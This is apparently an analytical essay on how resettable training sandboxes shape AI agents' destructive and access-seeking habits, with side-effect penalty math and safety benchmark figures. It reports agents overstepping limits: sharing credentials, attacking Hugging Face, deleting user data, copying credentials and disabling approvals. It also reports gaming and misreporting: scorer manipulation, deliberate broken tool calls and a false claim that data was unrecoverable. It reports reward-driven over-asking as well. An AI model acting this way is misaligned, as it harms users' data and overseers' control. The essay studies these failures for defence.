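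Disposable sandboxes resemble an extreme form of context swapping, because no agent inherits the environment. They remove the reason to prepare a workspace for later exploitation, but also the reason to look after it. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

### A package store that outlived the attempts

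A large-scale case of shared state arose by accident at OpenAI in 2026. In May and June, the company was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access or any approved way to contact one another. But they could reach a shared store of software packages, and files that an agent wrote there remained after its sandbox was gone.

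According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent made the first request on May 12, when it needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. Its reasoning shows that it didn't expect much to come of this. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and over time the store became a message board. Elsewhere in training, agents often began leaving notes on shared systems as memory for their own later use or to test how the system worked. Agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that others were present and that they could cooperate.

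Requests and personal notes fit the incentives, since both can help the agent that writes them before its attempt ends. It is less clear how much the habit grew. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that later caused most of the trouble and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed the systems around them more often as the run went on. Some of these probes earned a reward, and OpenAI says training then reinforced the behavior.

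In early July, heavy activity by agents in a security evaluation put the store out of service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. Evaluations resumed on July 7. By the next day agents had found another way to leave notes in the store, and a new message board was growing.

Rebuilding the store reset the environment but did not change the model's parameters. OpenAI notes that the agents came from a model trained while the earlier board existed. They may have kept the habit from that training, or they may have developed it anew, since they were again stuck on difficult tasks with access to a shared store.

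*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, examines what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent that founded the main board passed its unfinished research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Its work therefore outlasted its own attempt, which would have been impossible in a sealed sandbox.

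Access also survived, because agents posted credentials on the board, where agents that started later could use them. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is much closer to resource hoarding than anything in the robot experiments. The agents also didn't need a reward from a later episode to do this, since they could expect the group's help while they were still running.

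The agents also showed a kind of caution about irreversible actions. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had seen an answer by improper means. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. An agent couldn't undo having seen an answer, and expected to lose its score for it. Yet many agents in the same group were willing to break into an outside company's systems, where the damage would not affect their scores. The contrast is similar to that between the boxes in Sokoban, which agents learn to push carefully, and the box in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that the reward ignored.

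The pattern had exceptions. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Was it the shared store or the teamwork?

OpenAI instead believes the communication began as a habit learned in other training tasks. In a fraction of its training tasks, models have an official tool for delegating work to other agents and exchanging messages with them. Cooperation helps in those tasks, and OpenAI thinks the habit generalized to tasks without the tool. If so, the store gave the agents an opportunity to cooperate but may not have taught them to.

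The two explanations are compatible, because a habit that began in team training could still grow when it earned rewards through the store. But they lead to different predictions about sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to collect information for the others. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their runs deliberately and report what they could about the scorer. Training in teams that share a result could produce such behavior, and so could imitation of human teamwork. A persistent store would not be expected to produce it when agents are scored separately, because the agent making the sacrifice would only lose by it.

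Wijk and colleagues identified motives that were mostly tied to the current task. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Greenblatt lists obtaining solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials as other reasons. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes models that want reward in the current episode from schemers, which seek that reward to gain power later. Most of the agents' reasoning looks like that of the first group. They wanted access because they thought it would help them pass, which is weaker evidence for hoarding than wanting to keep it afterwards would be.

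They were also mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer. As a result, many agents spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores.

Hard tasks explain much of the activity. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise found that agents took forbidden shortcuts much more often when the approved route couldn't succeed. Agents that could do more reasoning also tended to participate more in the board, since they had longer to get stuck and to find it. The behavior also depended heavily on the agents' setup. When OpenAI later repeated these tasks with the instructions and software from its commercial products, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

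Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The evidence about training, including the rise in serious communication, therefore comes from OpenAI's own review of its models' written reasoning. OpenAI also had no comparison run in which agents trained on the same tasks without a shared store.

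Researchers could run such a comparison on a small scale by training copies of one model with a store that they wipe after every attempt, once a day or never, and giving half the copies team training as well. They could then give every copy a new, empty store. If only the copies with team training left notes for others, that would support OpenAI's explanation. If copies without team training also left notes, and did so more often the longer their store had lasted, then persistence would have had an effect of its own. The same runs could show whether agents that inherit a cluttered store ever learn to clean it for others.

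### Workspaces that last for months

Suppose an agent handles a long series of tasks in one workspace, in sessions that each receive a score. Credit for an action can reach the next m sessions. Obtaining a spare permission costs 1 point now and saves 0.2 points in each later session. Deleting its own old data saves the agent 0.5 points now and costs it 0.05 in each later session. Deleting a colleague's data also saves 0.5 points, and no later task of the agent's ever needs it. Ignoring discounting, the agent's gains are:

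| Later sessions that receive credit | Obtaining the permission | Deleting its own data | Deleting a colleague's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 20 | +3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 50 | +9 | −2 | +0.5 |

The top row describes a workspace that persists across sessions, each scored separately. The agent would learn the same things about deleting and acquiring as it would in a disposable sandbox, but it would also practice coping with what earlier sessions had left. As credit extends over more sessions, the agent becomes careful with its own data and has more reason to collect permissions. The colleague's data remains unprotected at every horizon, like the data folder that no test reads.

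Access can build up in a lasting workspace even if no agent learns to hoard it. Suppose one session in 50 obtains a particular permission because its task needs it, and nobody removes it afterward. After 100 sessions, there is an 87% chance that the workspace has that permission. Irreversible damage accumulates in the same way. If each session has a 2% chance of deleting a file that has no backup, there is an 87% chance that the file is gone after 100 sessions. A disposable sandbox resets before every attempt, so both chances stay at 2% per attempt.

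Composer 2's training includes a limited form of credit across sessions. When a long attempt fills the model's context, the model writes a summary and continues from it, and on hard problems it does this several times. The workspace persists, but the model keeps only what the summary contains. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote in the chain, including the summaries. A summary that omits something important tends to lead to a worse result, so training makes similar summaries less likely.

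In Cursor's experiments, these summaries consistently led to fewer errors than summaries produced by a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens. Composer 2 learned to preserve information for later stages of its work, across a gap in its memory, because the final reward also credited what it did before the gap. But the chain covers a single problem and ends with a single reward, so training doesn't reward the model for leaving the workspace in good order for a different task or another person.

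Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing training environments for long tasks, in which models should keep to their original task and permissions even if they come across exposed credentials, new tools or other agents that try to persuade them otherwise. Whether models would still do this in a real workspace may depend on how the environments score unused access. If they score only the finished task, an agent that keeps a spare credential will do at least as well as one that leaves it alone.

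## Charging for damage in environments that reset

The training system resets the environment only after the agent has finished, so it has a chance to inspect the damage first. In DeepSeek's sandboxes, for example, a scoring program could count the files marked as missing before the platform discards the writable layer. The sequence would be:

1. The agent ends its attempt.
2. A program measures what the agent changed or destroyed.
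3. The training system subtracts a penalty from the task score.
4. The platform resets the environment.

The penalty is a final reward, g(S_H), that depends on the state where the episode ends. It doesn't have to equal the real loss. In the earlier example of a file and a permission, a penalty of just over 2% of the owner's expected loss was enough to make deletion unattractive. Step 2 is harder because the program must distinguish damage from the changes the user asked for.

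### Comparing the data before and after

AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments, in which an agent writes code to carry out a user's requests. Some of its tests check the apps' data for the requested changes, and others check that nothing else in the data changed. If a user asks the agent to delete one playlist and it deletes two, it fails the task even though the requested playlist is gone.

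Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. It outperformed OpenAI's much larger o1 model by 9 percentage points. It learned to consult the documentation for each app and to make fewer unwarranted assumptions, and these habits probably also prevent some accidental damage. But a task counts as complete only if every test passes, so the completion rate doesn't separate collateral damage from other failures.

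The completion rate sets an upper limit on how often an agent caused damage that the tests can detect. If an agent completes 85% of its tasks, for example, it made detectable unwanted changes in at most 15% of them.

Rewarding an agent for the fraction of tests it passes can penalize damage too lightly. Suppose a task has eight tests and only one checks for unwanted changes. A destructive shortcut fails that test but always passes the other seven, so it scores 0.875. A careful approach passes all eight tests 60% of the time and only three the rest of the time, so it averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75. Training would favor the shortcut, even though it never completes the task. If the agent instead earned 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the shortcut would score 0 and the careful approach would average 0.6.

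*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on the fraction of AppWorld tests passed and evaluates on whether all of them pass. Partial scores help an agent learn from tasks it can't yet finish. Designers could keep that benefit and still protect the data by giving partial scores for progress but zero for any attempt that makes unwanted changes.

Comparing the final data with the original works best when nobody else is making changes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent's tool created a database table, another writer added a row to it, and the tool then removed the table to undo its own work. This deleted the new row too, but a test that compared only the first and last states would have found no damage, because the database looked exactly as it had at the start.

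The comparison also misses anything outside the recorded data. If an agent sends a private document to a stranger and then deletes its copy of the message, the mailbox may look untouched.

### Charging for lost options and for gained ones

Designers can't write a test for everything an agent might break, so some researchers have looked for general measures of side effects. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how much harder it has become for the agent to bring about other states of the environment. Let R(s, x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It equals γ raised to the number of steps the best route takes, so it is 1 for the current state and 0 for a state the agent can never reach. (If the number of steps is uncertain, R is an average.) The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

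penalty = average over states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

The baseline is usually the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing. If the agent deletes a folder it can't restore, R(s, x) falls to zero for every state x that contains the folder. The penalty includes this loss even if the task's reward doesn't depend on the folder. The "max" sets the penalty to zero for any state that has become easier to reach.

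Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead uses a set of auxiliary goals. These goals are only for measurement, and the agent isn't supposed to pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty is

penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

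The vertical bars remove the sign, so an action receives a penalty whether it makes the auxiliary goals easier or harder to achieve. Both methods multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract it from the task reward.

If there are ten possible target states and each auxiliary goal is to reach one of them, the two methods use the same ten numbers and differ only in how they treat gains. The table gives the penalty in this case for four actions, each compared with doing nothing for one step.

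| Action | Effect on reachability | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder | Three states fall from 1 to 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Obtaining a spare permission | Four states rise from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Giving the permission back | Four states fall from 1 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deleting a colleague's data to free disk space | One state falls from 1 to 0, five rise from 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

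Both penalties discourage deletion, but only the one that counts gains discourages resource hoarding. In the earlier example, deleting the file and asking for permissions each earned the agent 2 points. With a weight slightly above 10, the penalty for deletion is about 3 points under either method, which outweighs the 2 points earned. The penalty for obtaining the permission is just over 2 points if gains count, and zero if they don't. The agent would still ask for permissions it needs. A permission that is certain to save 15 steps is worth 15 − 1 − 2 = 12 points after the penalty.

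Penalizing an agent only for losing options can encourage hoarding, because the agent can obtain a permission without penalty but is penalized for returning it. Penalizing gains as well doesn't fix this if the comparison covers only one step, since the agent is then penalized both for obtaining the permission and for returning it. Designers can instead compare the final state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, so that the agent is penalized for a permission it still holds but not for one it has returned.

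That baseline has its own problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to stop a faulty program from erasing some logs. Without the agent, the logs would be gone, so saving them counts as a gain in options. An agent penalized for gains could stop the program, collect the reward and then delete the logs itself to reduce the penalty.

If an agent will be switched off unless it intervenes, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to achieve them. Attainable utility preservation penalizes this increase heavily, while a measure that counts only losses doesn't.

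Neither formula accounts for whose loss matters. Deleting a folder of temporary files can make as many states unreachable as deleting a folder of family photographs, and reachability depends on what the agent can bring about, not what the folder's owner can. If the agent has read a file and could write it out again, the measured loss is small, even if the owner doesn't know the file is gone.

### When a reset looks like a repair

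To use these measures in training, designers have to estimate what the agent could still do after each action. If the estimate includes what happens after the reset, the deleted folder seems recoverable because it returns in the next episode.

With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps left before the reset, the reachability of a state with the folder would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, instead of 0. The penalty for deleting the folder would fall from 0.3 to about 0.12. With one step left, it would be 0.003. Damage would again reduce the agent's reward least just before the end, as in the Last Moment problem, even though the designers had added the penalty to prevent it. They can avoid this by computing reachability as if there were no reset.

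The same problem can affect methods that learn reversibility from experience. A method from Google infers reversibility from the order of events. When a glass falls off a table and breaks, the whole glass always comes before the broken one. When a rubber ball falls and bounces back, the ball is on the table both before and after it is on the floor. The researchers took pairs of moments from recordings of an agent, shuffled each pair and trained a neural network to put them back in order. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the method treats the change as irreversible.

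The recordings need no labels or rewards, but designers should cut them at each reset. If a recording spanned several episodes, it would contain a broken glass followed by a whole one, and the network's predictions of their order would become less certain.

One version of the method blocks actions that the network rates as irreversible, as in the pole-balancing test described earlier. Another subtracts a fixed penalty for these actions and leaves the choice to the agent. Google tested the penalty in a simulated field, where an indirect path led to a goal and walking on the grass left a permanent brown trail. Damaging the grass didn't affect the task reward. An ordinary agent tended to take the shortest route and spoil some of the grass, while the agent with the penalty stayed on the path.

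This resembles the box problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the reward also ignored the damage. The agent in Google's experiment learned to avoid a side effect that nobody had listed in advance, and each episode presumably started with fresh grass.

A penalty also lets an agent take irreversible actions when a task requires them. Google estimated that about half of all Sokoban levels need at least one, so a perfect filter, which blocks every irreversible action, would make those levels impossible to solve. The agent with the penalty solved virtually all levels and got stuck less often than the same algorithm without it.

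Reversibility was hard to detect in Sokoban, where only about 1% of actions were irreversible and one push that looked permanent could be reversed with 17 more actions. In office work, an agent that writes a report always goes from having no report to having one, so a network that learned only from the order of events might treat useful work as irreversible too.

### Practicing with an undo button

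*Learning to Undo* combines a reversibility penalty with a way to take actions back. The program keeps a running estimate, Φ, of how often the agent returns to a state within K steps of taking a given action there. It then changes the reward to

r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. An action that the agent always recovers from carries no penalty, and one that it never recovers from carries the full λ. If an action turns out at least three times as bad as the agent expected, the program also returns the agent to its previous state.

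The researchers tested this in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to walk past a cliff and loses 100 points if it falls. In the other, a taxi has to deliver a passenger and loses 10 points for every illegal pick-up or drop-off. Both agents lose 1 point for each ordinary step. The table shows averages over 100,000 episodes.

| | Cliff, no undo | Cliff, with undo | Taxi, no undo | Taxi, with undo |
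|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls or illegal actions per episode | 2.21 | 0.004 | 110.2 | 0.07 |
| Undone moves per episode | – | 3.4 | – | 111.5 |
| Average score | −399.8 | −179.8 | −1,652.9 | −567.1 |

The undo produced essentially all of the improvement. With only the reversibility penalty, falls rose slightly, from 2.21 to 2.38 per episode. The researchers suggest that frequent resets and moves that leave the agent in place distorted the penalty. In the cliff world, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so an agent that falls from the starting square is immediately back where it was. A measure based only on whether the agent returned can therefore rate that fall as reversible.

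An agent that practices with an undo button may learn to rely on it, and the taxi figures give some support for this. Without the undo, the agent took 110.2 illegal actions per episode. With it, the program undid 111.5 moves per episode and missed 0.07 illegal ones. If most of the undone moves were illegal, the agent was trying illegal actions about as often as before.

The published average scores add up only if an undone move loses no points, not even the usual 1 point for a step. If every undone move in the taxi world had lost the 10 points for an illegal action, the average score would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than without the undo. The undo therefore raised the score by canceling penalties rather than by getting the agent to avoid illegal actions.

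However, this is weak evidence about a fully trained agent. The taxi took nearly 700 steps per episode on a five-by-five grid, so the averages mostly describe agents that had barely learned the task. The program also lowered its estimate of an action's value before undoing the action, so it should eventually choose that action less often.

A better test would train one group of agents with the undo and another without it, then run both without it and count their accidents. The result should depend on how reliable the undo was in training. Suppose a risky move saves 3 points but causes 20 points of damage if the agent can't undo it. The move is worth 3 points if the undo always works, but if the undo fails with probability f, the move is worth 3 − 20f on average, which is negative once f exceeds 15%. Designers could therefore disable the undo at random in, say, a fifth of training episodes.

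If the agent can tell when the undo is available, it will learn to take the risk only then. That is reasonable as long as the signs of a working undo are the same in training and in use. A sandbox reset is a harder problem because it always works, so the agent doesn't have to check for it. *Leave no Trace* avoided relying on outside resets by letting the robot continue only when it could probably get back by itself.

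### Rating actions in advance

Waghmare and Sufi instead rate actions before an agent takes them. Their five classes run from R0, for calls that only read data, to R4, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. R1 requires exact restoration. R2 allows a limited difference that the user accepts, such as a leftover internal table in a database. The classifier assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognize.

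They applied the system to 536 tools and rated 333 of them R0 and 115 R4. These ratings are still drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, agreeing with the draft on 75 and choosing a more severe class for 67 and a less severe one for six. Some of the disagreement was about who could reverse the action and whether an outsider might have seen it.

The system is meant for deployed agents. Software asks a person to approve any action rated R2 or higher, which would have meant about 1.6 requests per run in recorded benchmark runs without an attack. Designers could also use the classes to set penalties in training. They would have to rate each action by its effects in real use, because in the sandbox, restoring the original image easily reverses any deletion.

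The system's rule that a deployment can treat a private file edit as R1 if it has first confirmed a saved copy would be particularly useful here. Suppose training subtracts 1 point per step and another 5 for deleting a file without a backup, with no penalty for deleting one that has a backup. If deletion saves 3 steps and making the backup takes 1, deleting the file without a backup gives the agent 3 − 5 = −2 points, while backing it up first gives 3 − 1 = +2. The agent would have a reason to make backups even though the reset undoes both the backup and the deletion.

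Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments show that restoring a backup isn't enough when other people are working on the same file, a situation that an agent training alone in its sandbox never encounters. In 48 trials, the researchers compared restoring a saved copy with more careful methods. Restoring the copy always erased any work added since it was saved. A method that merged the versions kept a colleague's changes if they were in a separate paragraph and stopped for review if the changes overlapped.

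### Simulated users who edit the same files

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits during a task. Instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead a model to run commands that erase those edits.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the edits had this effect, but one possible reason is that the agent usually works alone in its sandbox. An unexpected change there is probably a side effect of something the agent did, so reverting it restores a clean state without undoing anyone else's work. The same habit is harmful when a user is editing the files too.

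To change this, OpenAI introduced the simulated user described earlier and rewarded the agent for leaving the user's conflicting edits alone. The sandbox could still be deleted afterward, because the training system had already scored what happened to the edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with an added instruction in the command-line product to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

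OpenAI has since published scores for avoiding destructive actions. The table combines scores from several system cards. The last column counts only attempts in which the model also completed the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Avoided them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
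| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The scores rose considerably, but they don't isolate the effect of the simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 5 points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, which had gained 4 points over its predecessor. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which also had the additional instruction in its command-line product. OpenAI would need to train the same model with and without the simulated user to separate these effects.

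A different test shows that an agent can learn to leave a user's edits alone during ordinary work and still erase them when told to clean up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes long tasks in which an agent has to undo its own work in a folder that also contains a user's changes. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, scored only 0.08 for preserving the user's work and 0.01 for a perfect reversion.

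OpenAI then trained agents on this task directly, again with simulated user work to protect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work and 0.52 for perfect reversion, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The improvement was therefore mostly in undoing the agent's own changes correctly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra prompts designed to stop them from overwriting users' changes. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those prompts, while also making it more autonomous. In tests that deliberately placed user changes in the agent's way, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, which correspond to failure rates of 17% and 12%.

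Both models had a combined score of 0.44. Dividing it by each model's avoidance score shows that GPT-5.5 completed the task in 50% of the attempts in which it avoided overwriting, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 53%. Sol was slightly better at completing the task but slightly worse at protecting the user's changes.

It is also harder to get a high combined score by doing nothing. An agent that never touched a file would score 1.00 for avoidance and 0 for the combination, so training on avoidance alone could produce an agent that does very little. But an unfinished task lowers the combined score as much as a destroyed file does, so OpenAI needs both columns to see which kind of failure has changed.

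OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests for destructive actions in workplace apps such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. Every task had a safe route. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. The rate was 0.0% for both models when they were given a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

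These figures support a real improvement between the two models, but they can't extend the earlier series, because the tests were different and Sol already had a low rate. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy, so the improvement fits the idea that direct training can teach caution in environments that reset.

Astra was less restrained about access than about damage. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 real internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 for Sol. But it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failed code checks. Astra turned on every available action across the helper's connections and switched off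 approval for individual actions.

The broad permissions may have been the easiest way to make the helper work, so this case doesn't show that their purpose was to keep access for later. Still, the results are consistent with the comparison of side-effect penalties, where penalizing losses alone did not affect the gain from a spare permission. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

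### Learning from real users

A simulated user can object only to the kinds of damage its designers thought of. Cursor also trains its Composer models on sessions with real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards and updates the model. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

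In Cursor's training of Composer, no reset restores a user's project after a session, so damage lasts as long as it would with any deployed agent. But the credit horizon is short, because Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it deletes a folder and the user doesn't notice until a month later, the user's reaction comes too late to affect the reward for that session.

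Cursor's measures improved over the previous model. Users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures can still miss damage, because an unwanted deletion that nobody notices counts as an edit the user kept.

Training on real users also revealed two ways Composer could avoid a bad score. The first involved tool calls, the requests a model must write in a valid format to run a command or read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to write a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

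Composer's other way of avoiding penalties, which looked more like caution, was to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. It learned to do this because part of the reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was unclear, but a flaw in the reward meant that asking never became a bad choice. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply.

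Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula, but a simple invented one produces the same effect. Suppose Composer loses 1 point when a user rejects an edit and gets 0 when the user accepts it. Asking a question also gives 0. If the user accepts the edit with probability p, then

expected reward for editing = −(1 − p)

expected reward for asking = 0

Asking is better than making the edit for every p below 1. Even if the user would accept the edit 99 times in 100, the agent loses 0.01 points on average by making it. Training would keep pushing the agent to ask, even about perfectly clear requests.

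One simple repair is to deduct 0.1 points for each question, so the agent should ask only when the chance of rejection is above 10%. Another is to award 1 point for an accepted edit. Editing is then worth 2p − 1, where p is the chance of acceptance, so the agent should ask only when rejection is more likely than acceptance. The first repair makes the agent much more cautious. Even a 1% chance of a mistake may justify a question before deleting a folder with no backup, so a sensible scoring rule would also depend on how bad the mistake could be.

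Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then stabilized that rate by changing the reward. Even at a stable rate, Composer could still ask about harmless changes and make dangerous ones without asking. Cursor could check for this by recording separately how often Composer asks before edits it can easily reverse and before edits it can't.

A model may also ask too many questions because it is generally more careful. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, and that it may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. OpenAI provides prompts that developers can use as a starting point for adjusting this behavior.

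## Destructive actions by deployed agents and their possible causes

Within days of the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, developers began to report that it had deleted their data. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, Matt Shumer said the model had removed almost every file on his Mac, and Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database. 李 (2026), in *大模型安全拉响警报*, quotes a third developer, Joey Kudish, who also lost files but had backups.

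Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the file deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The deletions happened most often when the user had given the agent full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. The agent tried to point HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

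An agent can make this mistake by changing the HOME variable in one command and deleting the folder HOME points to in the next. If the change applied only to the first command, the second deletes the real home folder. In a training container, that folder might contain almost nothing the task needs, so the same mistake could go unpenalized. Agents also tend to clean up at the end of a task, when damage has the least time to lower the score. OpenAI's description of an honest mistake is therefore compatible with resets having played a role, because a careless routine can survive training without ever being directly rewarded.

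The explanation fits Shumer's case better than Lemos's. Wiping a personal folder wouldn't normally erase a database on a server, and Sottiaux's statement covered only deleted files. The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded by updating its documentation, steering users toward more restricted modes and adding safeguards.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database after he told it to make no further changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

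Both companies responded partly by limiting what their agents could access. Replit's change gives the agent a copy to work on, which makes deployment more like training. Limiting access can prevent much damage, but it doesn't make the agent more careful with the data it can still access.

### How often it happens

Public complaints can't show how often agents destroy data, because people don't post about sessions where nothing went wrong. If one victim in a hundred complains, ten complaints mean about a thousand losses, but those could have occurred in 100,000 sessions or in 100 million. An entry in the OECD's public record of AI incidents, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it doesn't give a rate either.

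The complaints also come disproportionately from people who had turned off the restrictions. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the deletions almost always happened in full-access mode. The agent may make the same mistake just as often in a sandbox, but there the command is blocked or destroys something disposable, so the user has nothing to report.

OpenAI has a better estimate from its own employees' coding sessions. It cut recorded sessions off at a certain point and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it was at the time and a record of earlier tool calls. A monitor then rated each turn for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4.

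Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers only behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol do this. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

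Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, Sol received 73 flags, or about one per 740 tasks. At that rate, an organization that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would get about 13 flags daily. The rate for deletions alone must be lower, because severity 3 also covers actions such as uploading sensitive data.

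In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It killed the programs running on them without asking and forcibly removed their worktrees, which are working copies of a project's code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

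Git normally won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless forced. So either Sol was warned that it might destroy somebody's work, or it forced the removal without checking for uncommitted changes. Both possibilities differ somewhat from the mistake with the HOME variable.

In a second case, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running, and Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. Sol had no permission to use the credentials, but it took them for an immediate purpose, so the case isn't evidence that it was hoarding access for later.

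### The figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports large improvements in Astra, which it released two months after Sol. One of the company's internal benchmarks uses computer tasks selected because they tend to provoke misbehavior. The table shows the share of these tasks that ended in an outcome the user wouldn't have wanted, using figures OpenAI published at Astra's launch.

| Model | Alone | With auto-review |
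|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review removed about four fifths of Sol's bad outcomes without changing the model. A company that only wants fewer accidents can get much of the benefit by having a second model check commands. The comparison with Anthropic's Claude models is rougher because OpenAI designed the benchmark and the two companies' built-in safeguards and computer tools differ. Newer models have appeared since, including those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

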